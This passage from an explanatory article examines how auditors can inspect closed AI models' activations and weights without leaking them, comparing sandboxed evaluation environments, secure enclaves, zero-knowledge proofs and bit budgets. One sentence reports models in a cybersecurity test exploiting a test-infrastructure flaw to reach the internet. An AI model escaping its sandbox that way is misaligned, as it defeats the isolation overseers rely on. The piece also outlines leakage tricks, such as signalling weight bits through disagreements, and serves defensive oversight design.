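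These are examples, so they don't settle when an evaluator must receive activations. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to black-box, grey-box (partial access to the internals) and white-box access, but this is their interpretation and isn't in the code.

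### Bringing the computation to the model

Auditors can use a model's activations without receiving a copy of them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors send programs to the provider, which runs them on the real model and returns the results. Auditors could first develop these programs on a mock model. The results may still be unsafe to release. Casper and colleagues warn that products of weights and activations might let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so they want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

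In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a stricter arrangement. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and designed it for rival governments that want to check each other's use of AI. It works as follows:

1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the traffic entering and leaving the provider's servers. They hash it in batches and send only the hashes to the verifier. The provider recomputes the hashes to make sure the taps send nothing else.
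2. The provider keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and records which hashes belong to which request.
3. The verifier later picks a random sample of hashes. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an evaluation environment, a group of isolated computers inside the provider's building.
4. The provider enters the matching data. At least three computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, rerun the model and test whether the results follow the agreed rules.
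5. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, the environment releases a short answer in a fixed format, and both sides see it.

The hashes serve as commitments. The provider must also record details that affect rounding, such as how many requests the servers processed together, so that the rerun matches exactly. The provider passes the final answer through its own equipment, which removes signals that the verifier's computer might have hidden in the timing or the light.

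The fixed format matters because the verifier's computer has had access to the secrets, and a free-form report could contain weights or users' text hidden in its wording. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem, and Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result.

Even a missing answer can leak a secret. A dishonest verifier could program its computer to disagree with the others whenever a chosen bit of the weights is 1. The environment releases nothing when the computers disagree, so the verifier would learn the bit from whether an answer was released. Cankaya therefore proposes limiting such faults and investigating if they exceed the limit, and notes that leaking even a few bits could matter.

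The design is a working draft, and some of its parts don't exist yet. It also covers only the machines everyone knows about. In a forum discussion of the paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government could hide whole data centres. Cankaya agreed that this was a serious problem but left it outside the design. A commercial provider could likewise serve some customers from machines the auditor never sees.

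The isolation must also hold against the model. According to eWeek, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure and reached the internet.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is an option that takes less computation. This protected part of a processor isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the program. The provider and the auditor could agree on a program, run it on the weights inside the enclave and release only its result.

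An enclave requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, its suppliers and the protection of its signing keys. Cankaya considers this too much to ask of rival governments. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A company and its national regulator may already trust the same manufacturer, so an enclave could be a reasonable choice for them.

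Charnock and colleagues add that these tools are still inefficient for large computations and require all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave also doesn't check whether a program is safe, so it will release the weights if the agreed program prints them.

### How much information each answer can carry

One way to compare these arrangements is to count the bits that leave the provider. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, or 8 KiB. A provider releasing one such vector for each of 32 layers and 1,000 tokens would send 262 megabytes. A million yes-or-no answers carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about the size of 15 activation vectors.

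These are upper limits, since predictable numbers carry less information than their size suggests, but the limit is still useful for weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 268 million bits at 16 bits per weight, so a million yes-or-no answers can reveal less than 0.4% of them, whatever the auditors ask and even if they pool their answers.

Smaller secrets can leak through relatively few answers. A hidden prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 17,000 bits, so a malicious program with access to it could reveal it in about 17,000 yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one person among a million.

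A limit on how many bits the interface reveals can't replace differential privacy, because a single bit is enough to reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. Suppose an auditor already knows that exactly 40 of 99 patients' records were included. The auditor adds one more patient to the list and asks whether more than 40 of the 100 were included. The answer covers 100 people, but it reveals whether the last patient's record was there.

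### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects | If queries repeat or recipients pool answers | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit per account | Slows theft of weights | The leak continues, and more accounts speed it up | Delay |
| Shared lifetime budget | Weights, if the cap is low enough | The leak stops at the cap | Too little data for much research |
| Random openings | Most of the trace in any one answer | Weights and activation vectors accumulate | May miss rare faults |
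| Exact averages | Individual vectors, if groups are fixed and separate | Overlapping groups can reveal individual vectors | Can't check a single reply |
| Fingerprints with a fixed projection | Parts of the activations and weights | Repeating a prompt adds almost nothing, but new prompts reveal more | A provider can cheat in the parts left out |
| Differential privacy | Individual records | The loss adds up, with a known maximum | Noise hides single replies and small changes |
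| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights and activations | Almost nothing accumulates, if each proof uses new randomness | No internal data to study |
| Evaluation environment | Everything except what the answers contain | Each answer can add a few bits | Must agree on questions and formats in advance |

Zero-knowledge proofs and evaluation environments suit private text better than query limits do, because they don't release even one conversation's activations. Proofs work best for fixed questions about how the provider computed a reply. An evaluation environment can run almost any test, but each side has to supply computers it trusts, and the site needs constant guarding.

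### A design with three levels of access

This example uses a hypothetical closed model with layers 4,096 numbers wide. It answers ten million requests a day and stays in service for a year. At launch, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights that reveals nothing about them. The limits below are one possible choice.

Customers with public access get replies but no log-probabilities, gradients, feature scores or activations. Each reply comes with a signed receipt. At the end of each day, a public source of random numbers picks 1,000 replies, and the provider sends the customers who received them zero-knowledge proofs that the replies came from the committed weights. Customers already know their own conversations, so nobody else has to read them.

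At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take one H100 about two and a half hours. The provider would need to serve the whole-number version of the model that these proofs cover. Customers who pool their proofs learn nothing more about the weights. FlashProve's commitment supports a limited number of proofs, but it would last almost two years at 1,000 separate proofs a day. No customer could use it up, because the random source determines which replies are proved.

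If the provider cheated on 1% of replies, the sample would almost certainly include a false one on the first day. The customer would still have to check the proof and report the failure.

Public access can't show why the model gave an answer. Casper and colleagues note that in some places, including the EU, people harmed by automated decisions may have a legal right to an explanation. A person denied a loan by the model would have to ask an auditor with deeper access to investigate.

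**Vetted access** lets ten organisations under contract run their own programs on the model's activations, using the provider's servers. They supply their own prompts, and the programs have no access to users' conversations, hidden prompts or training records. Each test returns one 8-bit number, such as the share of 1,000 prompts on which a small classifier found signs of deception in the activations.

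The ten organisations have a combined budget of one million bits for the year, divided into fixed shares, so even together they can't collect more than 0.4% of one matrix. The provider counts refusals and failures against the budget, just like answers, and releases results at fixed times.

Each month, the organisations also receive 100 average feature scores, computed from 100,000 users' conversations with noise that gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each user. All recipients get the same numbers, so they gain nothing by pooling them. The provider includes each user at most once a year to stop the privacy loss from adding up. At 16 bits per score, these averages use 19,200 bits a year, which leaves about 12,000 test results for each organisation.

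That is enough to compare many versions of a test, but not to train a sparse autoencoder on the auditor's own computers. But an attacker who broke into those computers would find summary results instead of raw activations. Organisations that handle confidential models already limit access internally. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes code names for private models and controls that let only the researchers testing a model see its output.

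An auditor could still submit a patient's record as a prompt and have a program report whether the activations look like those of a training record. The answer is only one bit, so the budget doesn't prevent this. A contract can forbid it, but a guarantee would require differentially private training.

Vetted auditors can't investigate a particular user's conversation. They also can't tell from an 8-bit result whether the provider ran their program on the model it serves, so someone else has to check that.

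For **on-site access**, a small inspection team that both sides accept works in an evaluation environment in the provider's building. Programs there can use the weights, activations, users' conversations and training records. They can also train copies of the model further to look for hidden abilities. The team visits four times a year and asks 50 questions each time.

The only permitted answers are true, false, unsure and error, a format that Cankaya cites from an earlier system for inspecting private files. If the computers disagree, there is no answer. Each question therefore has five possible outcomes and reveals at most 2.3 bits. A year's 200 questions reveal at most 464 bits, however many inspectors share the questions.

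One question can still cover a lot of evidence. For example, the team could ask whether 10,000 randomly chosen replies all came from the committed model. A provider that had cheated on 0.03% of its replies would have a 95% chance of failing. If the team had instead opened one random path for each reply, it would have seen about 91% of the rows in a 4,096-row layer.

The team can also check the monthly averages and rerun a random sample of the vetted auditors' tests. If 1% of the results were false, 299 reruns would give the team a 95% chance of finding at least one.

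The team also must not ask whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Counts of personal records must include noise, and all inspectors must share one privacy budget. The provider could allow exact answers about published books, because an auditor needs them to find unlicensed works and such answers don't expose a private individual.

People are harder to limit than programs. An inspector who memorised a 30-token sentence could leave with about as many bits as the whole year's answers contain. RAND warns that research secrets can leak through conversations or visible screens. So in this design, only programs read users' text and training records. Inspectors can look at activations from public prompts, and confidentiality agreements cover what they remember.

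On-site inspectors can't take away the evidence behind a verdict, so outsiders can't check the verdict. The fixed answers also can't describe an unexpected failure. For such cases, an independent arbiter could decide whether to release more, as Casper and colleagues suggest for disputed requests. The provider would then have to count the extra information against the same budgets.
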